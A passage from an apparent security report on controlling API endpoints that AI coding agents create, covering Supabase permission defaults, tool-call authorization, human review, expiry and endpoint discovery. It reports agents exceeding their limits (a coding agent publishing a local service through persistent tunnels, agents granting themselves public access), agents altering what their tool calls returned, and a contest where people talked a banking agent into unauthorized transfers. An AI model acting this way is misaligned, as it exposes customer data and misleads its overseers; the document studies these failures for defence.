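The staff lookup for account 17 reads personal data for an internal audience, so a person approves it. If an engineer later wants customers to use it through a chat window, the audience becomes the internet and somebody has to decide again. If customers could also change their accounts there, an agent could help write the endpoint but could not release it. The last row is this strict to prevent failures like the one on the Linkable site, where a stranger could create an order marked as paid.

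The rating should depend on the data the endpoint can reach. A lookup that shows only a customer's name still belongs in the bottom group if its database role can read the fraud note. The audience for an endpoint on a laptop is "local machine" only while nothing on the laptop can open a tunnel the way the agent session in Elastic's records did. A company that cannot block tunnels should apply the internet rows to its laptops too.

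Someone responsible for the data should approve the endpoint. The engineer who asked for it wants it to work and may not know who is allowed to see which data. For the support tool, whoever is responsible for customer records would decide which staff may read them, and a security engineer would check that the endpoint enforces that decision.

### Supabase's change of default

Supabase adopted the closed-until-granted approach for database tables during 2026. Under the old defaults, this statement was enough to publish a table:

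```sql
create table public.accounts (
  id bigint primary key,
  owner_id uuid,
  email text,
  plan text
);
```

Supabase's automatic grants let all three roles, including the one for visitors who had not logged in, read and change a table's rows unless row-level security prevented it. Supabase (2026) decided to end these grants because agents now create tables too, often with no person reviewing the change.

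Under the new defaults the same statement creates a table that the API cannot reach. To let customers read their own accounts, a developer or agent has to add:

```sql
alter table public.accounts enable row level security;

create policy "customers read their own account"
  on public.accounts for select to authenticated
  using (auth.uid() = owner_id);

grant select on public.accounts to authenticated;
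```

The function auth.uid() returns the ID of the logged-in user. Supabase recommends treating the three steps as a unit. Because the grant comes last, the table is never open without its rules, even if the script stops halfway. This version also gives logged-in users less access than the old defaults did. They can read rows but not change them, and visitors who have not logged in have no access.

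Supabase introduced the change in stages. From 28 April 2026, owners of new projects could choose the new behaviour. On 30 May, the company began making it the default for new projects, over a few weeks. It set 30 October as the date for applying the change to all existing projects.

Existing tables keep their current permissions. One line in Supabase's timeline implies that tables without explicit grants would stop working on 30 October, but the rest of the notice contradicts this, and the SQL it supplies affects only future tables. An app that leaked data in April will therefore keep leaking it until the owner fixes the app.

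There are many such apps. Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas* (2026) describes a September study in which the security firm UpGuard examined about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using Supabase. It found 16,326 databases with publicly readable tables, and more than half held some personal data. Supabase's security chief, Bil Harmer, responded that the company supplies secure defaults and that customers control how they configure their projects. But those defaults still left out tables made through the API, the route that AI assistants use. An owner can close an old table with one statement:

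```sql
revoke all on public.accounts from anon, authenticated;
```

This also breaks any page that relied on the access, which is probably why Supabase did not do it for everyone.

It is unclear whether Supabase took the 30 October step on schedule. Its changelog still listed the date in early October, and Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026) reported on 20 October that the date still stood. But on 11 November Supabase's guide to securing the API still listed the old automatic permissions for existing projects and described the change as under way. Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, shows none up to 13 November confirming the step. The documentation may be out of date. An owner can check a project by running the guide's query for the permissions new tables receive, and if it returns nothing, new tables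 start closed.

The new setting covers tables but not database functions. Postgres lets every role call a new function unless somebody revokes that permission separately, so a find_account function could stay open to visitors even when the accounts table is closed. The guide includes an SQL statement that revokes this permission for future functions.

### Whether the agent can approve itself

When a request fails because a grant is missing, the API returns an error with a hint that gives the role, the missing permission and the statement that would add it. Supabase presents this as a benefit because an agent can then correct its own mistake.

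Suppose an agent has built the accounts table and tests the search page without logging in. The database refuses the request and returns a hint to run `GRANT SELECT ON public.accounts TO anon`, which would let visitors who have not logged in read the table. If the agent runs it, the page works, but the hint does not mention row-level security, which may still be off if the agent created the table with SQL commands. In that case the agent has reproduced the old fault with one extra step.

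The change still helps. Tables that an agent creates and forgets stay closed. The grant is now an explicit line of SQL, so a program can search every proposed database change for "to anon" and block any that contain it. Owners can also have the database turn on row-level security for every new table. In a January review of its security work, Supabase (2026) described a one-click way to set this up. Following the hint would then produce an empty page rather than a leak, at least until somebody writes a careless policy.

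A grant counts as approval only if the agent cannot issue it. In Postgres, the role that creates a table owns it, and an owner can always grant access to its own table. An agent that can create tables in the area the API serves can therefore publish them, whatever the company's written policy requires. To test whether an agent can approve its own work, a security engineer can use the agent's credentials to create an empty table in that area and try to grant access to it.

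One remedy is to give agents narrower credentials. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) reports that since 6 October Supabase's MCP server has enforced the limits on an agent's access token. Before that, connecting an agent meant giving it a full-access token. A token now allows only read-only SQL unless its owner adds write permission. An agent with a read-only token can neither issue the grant nor create the table, so it writes the SQL to a file, which a release process with its own credentials runs after a check.

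Teams that want agents to build working databases can instead keep drafts and published tables in separate schemas, which are named areas within a database. Supabase's guide recommends keeping the tables meant for the API in their own schema and everything else in schemas the API does not serve. The agent gets a role that can create tables in a drafts schema but not in the served one, so outsiders cannot reach its tables whatever permissions it grants on them. A person publishes by adding a table or a view (a saved query that behaves like a table) to the served schema. By default a view reads with its owner's permissions and can bypass row-level security, so the person has to set its security_invoker option, which makes it use the caller's permissions.

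Confirmation prompts are a weaker safeguard. In November Supabase released version 3 of its command-line tool, which asks for confirmation before it changes a hosted project and defaults to "no". According to Releasebot's copy of the announcement, some commands in the previous version could reach a live database by default, and many changes ran without asking or with "yes" as the default answer. The new behaviour should prevent some accidents, but unattended runs can skip the prompt by adding --yes to the command, and an agent that can run the command can usually add the flag.

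### Checking each tool call against a fixed rule

Another way to stop an agent approving itself is to put a check between the agent and its tools. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, calls this pre-action authorization and presents a system for it, the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a signed record of what it may do and within what limits. When the agent tries to use a tool, the software running it pauses the request and passes the tool's name and inputs to a separate program. That program compares them with the record and a set of written rules, then allows or refuses the call and logs the decision. It uses no AI model, so the same request always gets the same answer. The program refuses the call if the record has expired or no rule covers the action.

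For the support tool, a company could give agents a publish_endpoint tool whose inputs are the address, the audience, the type of data and an end date. A rule might reject any internet audience and any end date more than 30 days away. If a customer tricked an agent into trying to publish the accounts table on the internet, the rule would block the request.

Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) under permissive rules and in none of 879 under the strictest rules, where a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding network time, a delay that would hardly matter when publishing an endpoint because that happens infrequently.

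The drop from 74.6% to zero is less impressive than it looks. Uchibeke says the strictest rules allowed no capabilities and set a transfer limit of $0, so an attack could succeed only by bypassing the check itself. The contest does show that attackers did not get past the program by persuading the model. It does not show how well the rules would separate good transfers from bad ones for an agent with real customers, and publishing rules would have to make that kind of distinction. Participants also chose which level to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system.

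The program's main weakness is that it checks only the call the agent declares. If the agent calls publish_endpoint, the rule can check the audience. If it calls a general tool for running shell commands, the rule can check only the text of the command, perhaps ./setup.sh. That script might install a package, or it might open a tunnel to the accounts service. A rule that blocks a well-known tunnel program by name fails when the agent renames the program or writes its own. Uchibeke accepts that actions outside the tool interface need a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. For publishing, the sandbox has to block outside connections by default and allow them only through the publish_endpoint tool.

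The system also evaluates each call separately, so an agent could get approval for a table, a function and a policy that are each harmless but together expose every account. Uchibeke's design includes a third outcome, referring the request to a person, but the reference version did not yet implement it. A company that wants to follow the "person approves" entries in the table above would have to build that step itself.

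*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) gives some idea of how much rules over tool calls can miss. The researchers recorded each call's name, inputs and reported result, then ran fixed rules over the records. On three benchmarks, the rules caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. That rose to 79.8% when the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and security-relevant details in a structured form. The rules wrongly flagged about 7% of runs in both versions. These checks ran after the event and covered tasks such as email and customer service, so the percentages may not carry over to publishing. But a check that runs before each call has less information than these did, because there is no result to inspect.

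### How much a person can review

Suppose a company's agents create 40 endpoints a day, and it takes 15 minutes to review each one properly by reading the code, checking who can call the endpoint and trying one request from the wrong account. Reviewing everything takes 10 hours a day. One engineer who can spare four hours reviews 16 endpoints and leaves 24 unreviewed each day. After a five-day week, 120 endpoints are waiting, and the engineer will be under pressure to approve them unread.

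If software sorts the endpoints by risk and sends only the riskiest fifth to an engineer, the engineer has eight to review, which takes two hours. The number of faults missed depends partly on how well the software sorts. Suppose 4 of the 40 endpoints have a serious fault, 3 of those 4 are in the riskiest fifth, and the engineer notices 80% of the faults in the endpoints they read. Two hours of review then catch 2.4 faults a day on average. Reviewing the other 32 endpoints would take eight more hours and catch another 0.8.

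If the sorting is no better than chance, the same two hours catch only about 0.6 faults, and more than three a day get through. The sorting should therefore use facts that the agent can't misstate, such as the permissions recorded in the database or the address the service listens on. An agent's description of its endpoint is poor evidence. Hua and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

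The engineer can also spend half an hour a day on two endpoints picked at random from the 32 that the software passed. Over 20 working days, those 40 endpoints should contain about one fault if the sorting works as in the first example and about four if it is useless. The sample is small, but it would give some warning that the sorting is failing.

### How well people review AI-written changes

The 80% above is an assumption, and little data exists to replace it. Measuring the actual rate would require planting faulty endpoints among AI-written changes and counting how many the reviewers caught. The evidence on human approval is mostly indirect, and much of it is discouraging.

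Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* quotes UpGuard's researchers as saying that AI coding agents had built all the exposed sites without people being aware of how the sites were configured. This is the researchers' impression, since they could not see who had read what. But they also found databases whose developers had tried to protect their data by turning on row-level security and had written bad rules, as happened at Linkable.

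Warnings have not solved the problem either. According to its January review, Supabase labels tables that lack row-level security, emails their owners and sends weekly summaries of security problems. UpGuard could still read tables in more than 16,000 databases that September. Some of the data may have been public on purpose, and some owners may never have read the emails. Owners can easily put off dealing with a warning about an app that already works, but if a release requires approval, someone has to decide whether to publish it.

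Reviewers also tend to check whether the software does what they asked for, as the colleague in Ugochukwu's example did. Hua and colleagues found a similar weakness in an automated benchmark that compared the final state of a database with the expected one and ran some task-specific checks. An agent could break a rule along the way and still pass. The researchers relabelled 388 runs from two benchmarks to record which had followed the rules.

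It would probably help to give the reviewer a list of every endpoint that the change adds or opens, produced by a program instead of the agent. The reviewer can then decide who should be able to call each one without hunting for a stray route in several hundred lines of code. The approval should also cover only the version the reviewer saw. Hua and colleagues' system does this for individual actions by tying each approval to the exact tool and inputs, so permission to send an email to one recipient does not cover sending it to another. For the support tool, approval of a lookup that returns the name and plan should lapse if the agent later adds the fraud note.

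### Expiry dates by default

Reviewers will miss some faults, and agents will leave endpoints behind after their tasks end. An expiry date on every endpoint limits how long either problem lasts. In most systems, an endpoint instead stays open until somebody remembers to close it, as the healthcare startup's health-monitoring endpoint did for eleven months.

If the company creates 40 endpoints a day and none expire, it will have 10,000 live endpoints after a year of about 250 working days. If each endpoint expires after 20 working days unless someone renews it, and people keep one in ten, it will have about 1,700. That total includes the 800 created in the past 20 working days and roughly 900 older ones.

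A database grant in Postgres has no end date, so the company has to add one. A scheduled job can revoke the grant on the chosen day, but if the job fails, the table stays open. It is safer to put the date in the access rule:

```sql
create policy "customers read their own account until 15 January"
  on public.accounts for select to authenticated
  using (auth.uid() = owner_id and now() < '2027-01-15');
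```

After that date, customers get no rows, even if nobody takes any action. The rule does not apply to the company's own server code or to functions that run with the table owner's permissions, so those need their own end dates.

When an agent's token expires, the agent can no longer make changes, but any table it has opened stays open to the public. Supabase's scoped tokens can last up to a year, and a feature it introduced in May allows temporary database access for up to 90 days.

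How long an endpoint should last depends on its use. A preview for one colleague might last a day, and an internal tool a month. A short lifetime does not make a carelessly built endpoint safe, since a stranger can copy a small database in minutes. Expiry can break something that people depend on, so the owner should get a warning a few days ahead and be able to renew easily. But if renewing takes one click and no thought, people will renew everything. The renewal page could show how many requests the endpoint has received since the last renewal and from whom, and block renewal if there were none.

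## Finding endpoints that no one registered

A publishing policy covers only the endpoints that go through it. A database table that an agent opened last spring, an app that someone in finance built on an outside service and a tunnel on an engineer's laptop all stay open until somebody finds them. A company can look for them by searching its code, inspecting its network traffic, probing its systems from the outside as a stranger would, and checking its developers' machines. The table applies these methods to four endpoints like the ones in the cases above.

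| Endpoint | Code | Live traffic | Outside scan | Developers' machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debug route in the company's own code that nobody calls | Found | Missed | Found only if the scanner guesses the address | Missed |
| Supabase table that an agent created with a typed command | Found only if the agent saved the command | Missed, because requests go to Supabase and not to the company's gateway | Found if a public page requests it | The command may be in the records |
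| Account lookup that an employee built with an app builder | Missed | Missed | Found if a search engine has indexed it | Visits to the builder's site may be in the records |
| Tunnel from a laptop | Missed | Missed | Rarely found | Found if the laptop runs monitoring software |

### Reading routes out of the code

A program can read an application's code and list every address and operation it defines. This is difficult mainly because code often splits an address across files. One file may send every request starting with /accounts to a second file, and the second file may define /debug. The program has to join the pieces to find /accounts/debug. Older tools do this with hand-written rules for each programming framework.

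Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OOPS*, replaced those rules with an AI model that finds the address fragments in each file, works out which files refer to each other and assembles the full addresses. They tested it on 12 APIs in five programming languages, comparing its output with lists of endpoints that two experts had agreed on after reading the code. On average it found 98.5% of the endpoints, and 99.2% of those it reported were real.

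The few endpoints it missed were login endpoints, which an auditor would particularly want to see. One application, Ur-Codebin, sets its login address inside a security component instead of declaring it as a normal route. Respector, an older rule-based tool for Java, missed the same endpoint. The false reports included a static file and some ordinary web pages.

Asking a coding agent to list the routes would be easier, but the simple agent that Chen and colleagues also tested found only 54.7% of the endpoints on average and 12.5% in the worst case. They used GPT-5 mini, a small model, and current models should do better. But a partial list looks just like a complete one, so it is worth testing the agent first on an application whose routes are already known. Rule-based tools can be uneven too. ExpressO, which supports a single JavaScript framework, found every endpoint in one application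 and 20.8% in another.

A company can also start the application during its build and have the framework print its routes. This catches routes that the code assembles at startup, though a login address like Ur-Codebin's may still be missing. The reviewer can then compare the list with the previous build's to see which endpoints each change adds.

Code can also contain routes that never run in production. Java applications built with Spring can turn components on or off through settings called profiles, so a debug route may be active only on test machines. *Generating Accurate OpenAPI Descriptions from Java Source Code* (2024) presents a code-reading tool that its authors believe is the first to take profiles into account. With other tools, someone has to check whether each route is live in production.

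### Watching live traffic

A discovery tool at the gateway records requests and groups those that look alike. Cloudflare's *Discovery* gives the example of /profile/238 and /profile/392, which its product merges into one endpoint with a variable at the end. The tool can find endpoints however they were created, including ones whose code the company has lost, but only if someone calls them and the calls pass through the gateway.

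Products differ in how many requests an endpoint must receive before they list it. Cloudflare lists an endpoint only if it receives at least 500 successful requests in ten days. If support staff use an endpoint to look up 40 accounts a day, it receives only 400 requests in that time and is never listed, though a stranger may need only one request to copy a small accounts table. Cloudflare also ignores requests that come directly from Workers, small programs that run on its own servers, so it doesn't list an endpoint that only Workers call.

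Searching the logs directly avoids the threshold. Brown suggests starting with one domain and a week of logs from internet-facing servers, and checking which logged addresses are missing from the inventory.

Internal calls are another gap because programs inside a company often call each other without going through a gateway, as Chandramouli and Butcher note. A sensor next to the application can detect those calls. Prisma Cloud's *API Discovery* describes one that inspects requests to an application and reports newly learned endpoints every 30 minutes.

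Grouping requests into endpoints is hard. A tool that groups too little lists every account number as a separate endpoint, while one that groups too much treats /accounts/debug as part of /accounts/{id}. In *APISENSOR*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared their tool with existing ones on more than 10,000 requests to six web applications. The results differed widely when they mixed the traffic, as a shared gateway would.

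| Tool | Reported endpoints that were real | Real endpoints found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optic | 24.0% | 38.9% |
| mitmproxy2swagger | 24.2% | 19.2% |
| APICARV | 68.2% | 98.5% |
| APISENSOR | 98.3% | 84.9% |

Optic and mitmproxy2swagger are open-source tools that turn recorded traffic into specifications. On traffic from one application at a time, mitmproxy2swagger found at least 97.8% of the endpoints. But a company that tests a tool on a single application may get a misleading impression of how it will perform at a gateway, which carries traffic from many applications.

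The right-hand column covers only endpoints that received requests while the researchers were recording. Yang and colleagues generated the traffic by using the applications in a browser, and they warn that endpoints behind rare conditions or particular user roles may stay hidden. The results for APICARV suggest that coverage depends heavily on the traffic. It found 98.5% of the endpoints when the researchers supplied the traffic, but between 9% and 28% when Chen and colleagues had it produce its own by clicking through four other applications for 30 minutes.

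*BacAlarm* (2025) reports that its method found over 95% of endpoints in traffic from a year-long project with an industry partner, and that simpler grouping methods tended to miss rarely used ones. Here too, the tool's makers ran the test themselves. Neither study of traffic tools included the commercial products companies are most likely to buy.

Vendors' figures are difficult to check. Akamai claims that its product often finds 30% to 40% more endpoints than a company has documented. Some of these might be serious, but a tool that groups badly would also report extra endpoints, as Optic did. A buyer could run the product for two weeks on an application whose endpoints engineers have already listed by hand, then count how many of the extra ones are real.

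### Scanning from outside

An outside scan starts with addresses that might belong to the company and tests which ones respond. Address records and certificates, the files that let a website use an encrypted connection, are good sources of domain names to test. Brown recommends regularly checking which domains the company controls and where each one points, because an old domain may still lead to a running service.

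Of the four methods, only this one directly tests whether a stranger can reach the endpoint, and it needs no cooperation from whoever built the endpoint. However, a scan may find a server but miss its endpoints. If the server's front page returns "not found", the scanner won't find /accounts/debug unless it guesses the path. For apps that query a database from the browser, a scanner can record the requests that the page sends, as Palmer's script did.

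The worst gap in searching for the company's domain is that it will not find projects employees put on hosting services such as Vercel and Hugging Face, which give projects addresses under their own domains. Searching for the names of internal products and customers may help.

Padilla concluded that no single source was adequate for finding MCP servers. The search of certificate logs matched only names containing "mcp", so it would miss a server called tools.example.com. Directories list only servers that somebody has submitted or that a program has collected, and search engines for connected machines may take days to list a new server.

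A scan from the internet also misses endpoints reachable only from inside the company's network. A compromised laptop or a misled agent on that network could still call them, so it makes sense to run the same scan from an ordinary office connection.

### Watching processes and connections on developers' machines

Monitoring software on a laptop records which programs start, which program started each one, what files they change and what addresses they contact. This is often the only useful way to find tunnels, which bypass the company's gateway and use the provider's address. Security companies call the laptop an "endpoint", a different meaning from the one in "API endpoint".

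Mika Ayenson's article for Elastic Security Labs, *Living off the coding agent*, explains how investigators found the Mac on which a Claude Code session had published a local service. One search started from a web domain with a bad reputation on VirusTotal, which collects security verdicts on files and addresses, and another from alerts about the machine's behaviour. Both led to the same session on 23 July.

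The software had already been flagging tunnel and VPN programs on the machine since 20 July, and the number of programs started by AI tools rose sharply on 22 July. Neither sign would mean much alone on a developer's laptop. On 23 July several detection rules fired, each covering part of what happened.

| What the records showed | Detection rule |
| --- | --- |
| Requests with a username and password to a free tunnel address | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain |
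| Contact with the Cloudflare service that sets up quick tunnels | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service |
| Settings that restart the app and its tunnels automatically | Persistence via GenAI Tool |
| Searches for related running programs | Process Discovery via Built-In Applications |
| Programs started by an AI tool, many of them routine | GenAI or MCP Server Child Process Execution |

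No single rule covered the whole sequence, and the parent program was an approved agent with a valid signature from its maker, so an analyst could reasonably have dismissed any one of these alerts. Elastic advises against automatically closing such alerts just because the agent is trusted. It recommends noting early when a destination is a tunnel service, then reconstructing the session. A tunnel launch followed by requests to its public address and a setting that keeps it running is much stronger evidence of a published service than one domain's reputation.

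The link between a connection and the agent behind it is easy to lose. Elastic found that Claude Code mostly started shells, which then started the other programs. A rule that looks only at connections made by the AI program, such as Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain*, could therefore miss one made by a separate tunnel program. Another Elastic rule looks for an AI tool anywhere in the chain of parent programs behind an alert, but that chain can break. On the Mac, the tunnel program ngrok first ran under a shell and later under launchd, the part of macOS that starts programs automatically, which made the operating system its parent.

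The records omitted the options the session gave to the Cloudflare program, so they don't show directly which local service it published. They also included passwords, because the session put them in its commands, so the monitoring logs themselves need protection.

False alarms are common. Elastic expects its rule about new domains to fire whenever developers try out an AI integration or an MCP server. A company could reduce false alarms by approving one tunnel service and having analysts investigate any use of another. The monitoring covers only machines that have the software installed, which usually leaves out personal computers and may leave out agents that run on a cloud provider's servers.

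### Comparing the specification with live traffic

Finding an endpoint does not show whether anyone meant it to exist. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend running discovery tools on live systems and comparing the results with the declared specifications, which they call reconciliation. They class this as an advanced control, while keeping an inventory and running scheduled scans are among the basic controls, which they want every organisation to adopt immediately.

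In the simplest version, a program takes each operation and address from the traffic and looks for it in the specification. Suppose the support tool's specification lists GET /accounts/{id} and PATCH /accounts/{id}, and a week of traffic contains GET /accounts/17, GET /accounts/debug and GET /v1/accounts/17. The program reports the /v1 address because it matches nothing in the specification. It will miss GET /accounts/debug if it accepts any text as an account number. The specification requires a whole number there, so a program that checks the type will report this route too.

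PATCH /accounts/{id} is in the specification but not in the traffic. Perhaps nobody edited an account that week, or perhaps the edits took a route that the discovery tool cannot see. If staff say they edited accounts on Tuesday, the tool is missing some traffic.

The program has to compare the fields in the replies as well as the addresses, or it will not detect that GET /accounts/17 has started returning the fraud team's note. The comparison doesn't help if the specification came from the same traffic. Prisma Cloud can export the endpoints it discovers as a specification, which is a convenient first draft, but every endpoint will match it, including those nobody wanted. Supabase's automatic documentation has the same problem, so a person has to approve either list before it can serve as the standard.

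Many mismatches between an API and its documentation turn out to be gaps in the documentation. Yang and colleagues found that Dify, a popular open-source platform for building AI applications, used several endpoints that its documentation omitted, including one for managing API keys. A core Dify collaborator confirmed that the documentation had fallen behind the code. The endpoints were a normal part of the product, but a security team working from the documentation would not have known to test them.

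Brown suggests sorting mismatches by whether the endpoint faces the internet, touches sensitive data or can change anything, and by who uses and owns it. An endpoint without an owner should get a temporary one immediately. The next step is to limit access and decide later whether to keep the endpoint.

A company can use the logs to decide how to restrict an unregistered endpoint. If GET /accounts/debug received six requests, all from one engineer's laptop, the company can block it immediately and ask the engineer about it afterwards. If GET /v1/accounts/17 belongs to an old version that a partner calls 3,000 times a day, blocking it would break the partner's system. Adding the missing ownership check is safer, as long as somebody does it that day.

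Brown also recommends tracking the share of observed endpoints that are missing from the inventory. If 30 of 120 are missing, the rate is 25%. The rate may rise when a company adds a new discovery method and finds endpoints it previously missed, so a rise in the first few months is not necessarily bad news.

### Estimating how many are still missing

Comparing two lists of endpoints made by different methods can give a rough estimate of how many endpoints appear on neither. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

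Suppose a company finds 180 routes in its code and 120 in its traffic, and 90 are on both lists. It has found 180 + 120 − 90 = 210 different endpoints. The traffic contained 90 of the 180 routes in the code, or half. If traffic reveals half of all endpoints, the total is twice 120, or 240 (180 × 120 / 90). About 30 endpoints would then be on neither list. The usual margin of error for chance is about 17 either way.

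The calculation assumes that the methods are independent, meaning that an endpoint in the code is no more likely to receive traffic than one outside it. This is rarely true. An official endpoint is usually in the main repository and has regular users whose requests pass through the gateway. One that an agent made for a single task may be missing from both the repository and the gateway's traffic. The overlap is therefore larger than it would be by chance, which makes the estimate too low.

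Suppose a company has 100 official endpoints and 100 that agents made. The code search finds 90 of the official ones and the traffic search finds 80, with 72 on both lists. Of those that agents made, the code search finds 30 and the traffic search finds 10, with 3 on both lists. The combined totals are 120 from code and 90 from traffic, with 75 on both lists, which gives an estimate of 144 endpoints instead of the true 200.

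The estimate of 240 does not include endpoints that neither method can reach, such as laptop tunnels and apps on outside services, however many there are.

In Padilla's data, one search confirmed 464 MCP servers and the next, three days later, confirmed 296, of which 271 were also in the earlier search. The formula estimates a total of 464 × 296 / 271, or about 507. Yet Padilla's four searches together confirmed 640 servers, and Censys estimated more than 21,000. Some of the gap exists because servers came and went and Censys counted more broadly. But both searches also used the same eleven sources, so they were likely to miss the same servers.

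Errors in the lists can make the estimate too high. If 30 of the 180 routes in the code never run in production, the estimate should be 150 × 120 / 90 = 200. A traffic tool that reports nonexistent endpoints also raises the estimate. Once engineers remove dead routes and false reports, the result is better treated as a minimum than as a best guess.

An outside scan can check the estimate of 240 endpoints. If the estimate is right, about one endpoint in eight is on neither list, so a scan that finds 20 endpoints should find two or three that neither list includes. If it finds eight, the estimate is much too low.

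### How often to scan

A scan finds only what is running at that moment. Padilla found that 41.6% of confirmed MCP servers did not answer 72 hours later, and this figure can be used to estimate how many servers a periodic scan would miss.

If a server's chance of disappearing in the next hour does not depend on its age, its chance of surviving for t hours is e^(−t/L), where L is the mean life in hours. Since 58.4% survived for 72 hours, e^(−72/L) = 0.584, which gives L ≈ 134 hours, or about five and a half days.

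Now suppose that new servers appear evenly over time and that a scan finds every server that is up. One that appears just before a scan will almost certainly be found, while one that appears just after a scan has to survive the whole interval, T. Averaging over all the possible starting times gives the share that scans catch:

(1 − e^(−T/L)) / (T/L)

The share is about 57% for a weekly scan (T = 168 hours) and about 92% for a daily scan. The last column of the table gives the results for endpoints that last four hours on average, which might be closer to what an agent creates for a single task.

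| Time between scans | Found, if mean life is 134 hours | Found, if mean life is 4 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | More than 99% | 88% |
| 1 day | 92% | 17% |
| 1 week | 57% | 2% |
| 30 days | 19% | Less than 1% |

The 134-hour mean life is a shaky estimate because a server that failed to answer may only have been down. If half of the missing servers came back later, the true loss was 20.8%, the mean life is about 309 hours and a weekly scan catches 77%. In a steady population, about as many servers should appear as vanish, but Padilla found only 25 new ones and 193 missing. This gives some reason to suspect that some of the missing servers were only down, though the number of servers may really have fallen, or the search may have been slow to pick up new ones.

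The loss rate also varies. At the 22% rate among the 41 servers in the most severe category, a weekly scan would catch about 76% of such servers.

Weekly scans also look more effective than they are, because any single search finds mostly long-lived servers, the short-lived ones having usually gone. Suppose half of new servers last an average of one day and the other half an average of 30 days. At any moment, about 97% of running servers are long-lived. Someone who rechecked the servers found in one search three days later would find about 12% gone and conclude that a weekly scan catches 86% of new servers. It actually catches about 52%, because it misses most of the one-day servers.

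A company can scan one part of its network every hour for two weeks and count how many of the endpoints it finds would have appeared in a weekly scan. If most endpoints last only a few hours, even daily scans will miss most of them, and the only dependable record is one that the platform or the agent's tools write when they create the endpoint.

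## Recording what each endpoint does and who owns it

When an endpoint is created, the platform or the agent's tools need to record its specification, along with an inventory entry for where it runs, who is responsible for it and when it should be shut down.

### What NIST asks for before an API runs

Chandramouli and Butcher make eight recommendations for the period before an API goes live. The first is that every API must have a specification, which can start as an ordinary document or a few wiki pages but should later move to a machine-readable format such as OpenAPI. The specification should also include a schema for each request and reply that lists the fields, their types and their permitted values. For example, a schema might require a name to be text shorter than 100 characters.

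The inventory should cover both internal and public APIs. Each entry should hold or link to the specification, name an owner, and describe the running service, including its addresses, its traffic and error rates, and whether its access rules are in force. Chandramouli and Butcher want the owner named so that someone who notices a problem in a running service knows whom to call.

Their more advanced recommendations add labels to individual fields, showing who may see each one and whether it holds sensitive data such as health or payment details. For the support tool, part of the specification might look like this:

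```yaml
/accounts/{id}:
  get:
    security:
      - staffLogin: []
    x-permission: accounts.read
    parameters:
      - name: id
        in: path
        required: true
        schema: {type: integer, minimum: 1}
    responses:
      "200":
        description: One customer account
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              type: object
              properties:
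                name:  {type: string, x-data: personal, x-visible-to: support}
                email: {type: string, x-data: personal, x-visible-to: support}
                plan:  {type: string, x-data: business, x-visible-to: support}
```

OpenAPI lets a company add its own fields to a specification if their names begin with "x-". If the fraud team later wants its note from the same endpoint, the specification can use such a field to label fraud_note as visible only to that team. The label has no effect until a program reads it, but a gateway can use it to remove the note from everyone else's replies. Chandramouli and Butcher prefer filtering at the gateway to filtering inside each application, which they consider harder to get right and to audit.

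The March 2026 update to Chandramouli and Butcher (2025) added two appendices, which list the risks by category and the controls by stage of an API's life. The recommended inventory fields do not include who or what wrote the API.

### What to record when nobody designed the endpoint

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, puts "improper inventory management" ninth on its 2023 list for APIs. Wallarm's *API9:2023 Improper Inventory Management* calls it a process problem that leads to technical failures, such as endpoints and data flows that nobody knows about. Traceable's *Unpacking OWASP's API9:2023* (2023) recommends recording each server's environment (production or test, for example), its API version and who should be able to reach it. A forgotten test copy of the support tool that holds real accounts would show up in such a list.

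This advice works best when somebody designed the API and can fill in the gaps later. For an endpoint that an agent made, the entry also needs the agent, the model and the task, the credentials involved, the data within reach, a named human owner and an end date. Here is a full entry for the support tool, with invented names:

```yaml
endpoint: GET /accounts/{id}
purpose: Support staff look up one customer account by its number
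access_rule: Support staff may read any account. Nobody else may call this.
specification: accounts-support.yaml, version 3
runs_on: account service, production, two copies
reached_through: internal gateway only
returns: name, email, plan
data_within_reach: name, email, plan
database_role: support_lookup (read only)
made_by:
  agent: coding agent, session 4471
  model: example-coder-4, release of 14 October 2026
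  task: ticket SUP-212, "Let support staff look up an account"
  asked_by: Tomasz Wilk, support tools engineer
published_with: release pipeline credential, which the agent does not hold
owner: Ruth Adler, head of customer records
deputy: Owen Pryce, customer records
approved: 4 December 2026, version 3 only, by Ruth Adler and Ines Duarte (security)
expires: 4 January 2027
after_expiry: gateway refuses all requests
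last_request: updated daily from the gateway's logs
```

The model field lets a security team check only the endpoints made by a faulty model release. Suppose a company has 1,700 live endpoints, and the team discovers that one release often writes database policies that admit every logged-in user. If that release made 130 of the endpoints, checking them at 15 minutes each would take about 33 hours. Without the field, the team would have to check all 1,700, which would take 425 hours.

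The entry lists two credentials because they carry different risks. The database role limits what a stranger could read through the endpoint. The publishing credential shows what put the endpoint online, and so what else that credential might have opened. The line for data within reach should come from the role's actual permissions, not from what the endpoint returns.

The owner has to be a person who can decide to close the endpoint. An agent's account can't make that decision, and when the owner is a shared team mailbox, often nobody makes it. When an owner leaves the company, the entry should pass to the deputy or expire.

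A program can fill in most of the fields from the gateway's settings, the database and the agent's session log, but a person has to supply or confirm the purpose, the access rule and the owner. Doing this for every operation on every Supabase table would be tedious, so one entry can cover all four operations on a table if they share an owner, a group of callers and a credential.

### Generating a specification from code or traffic

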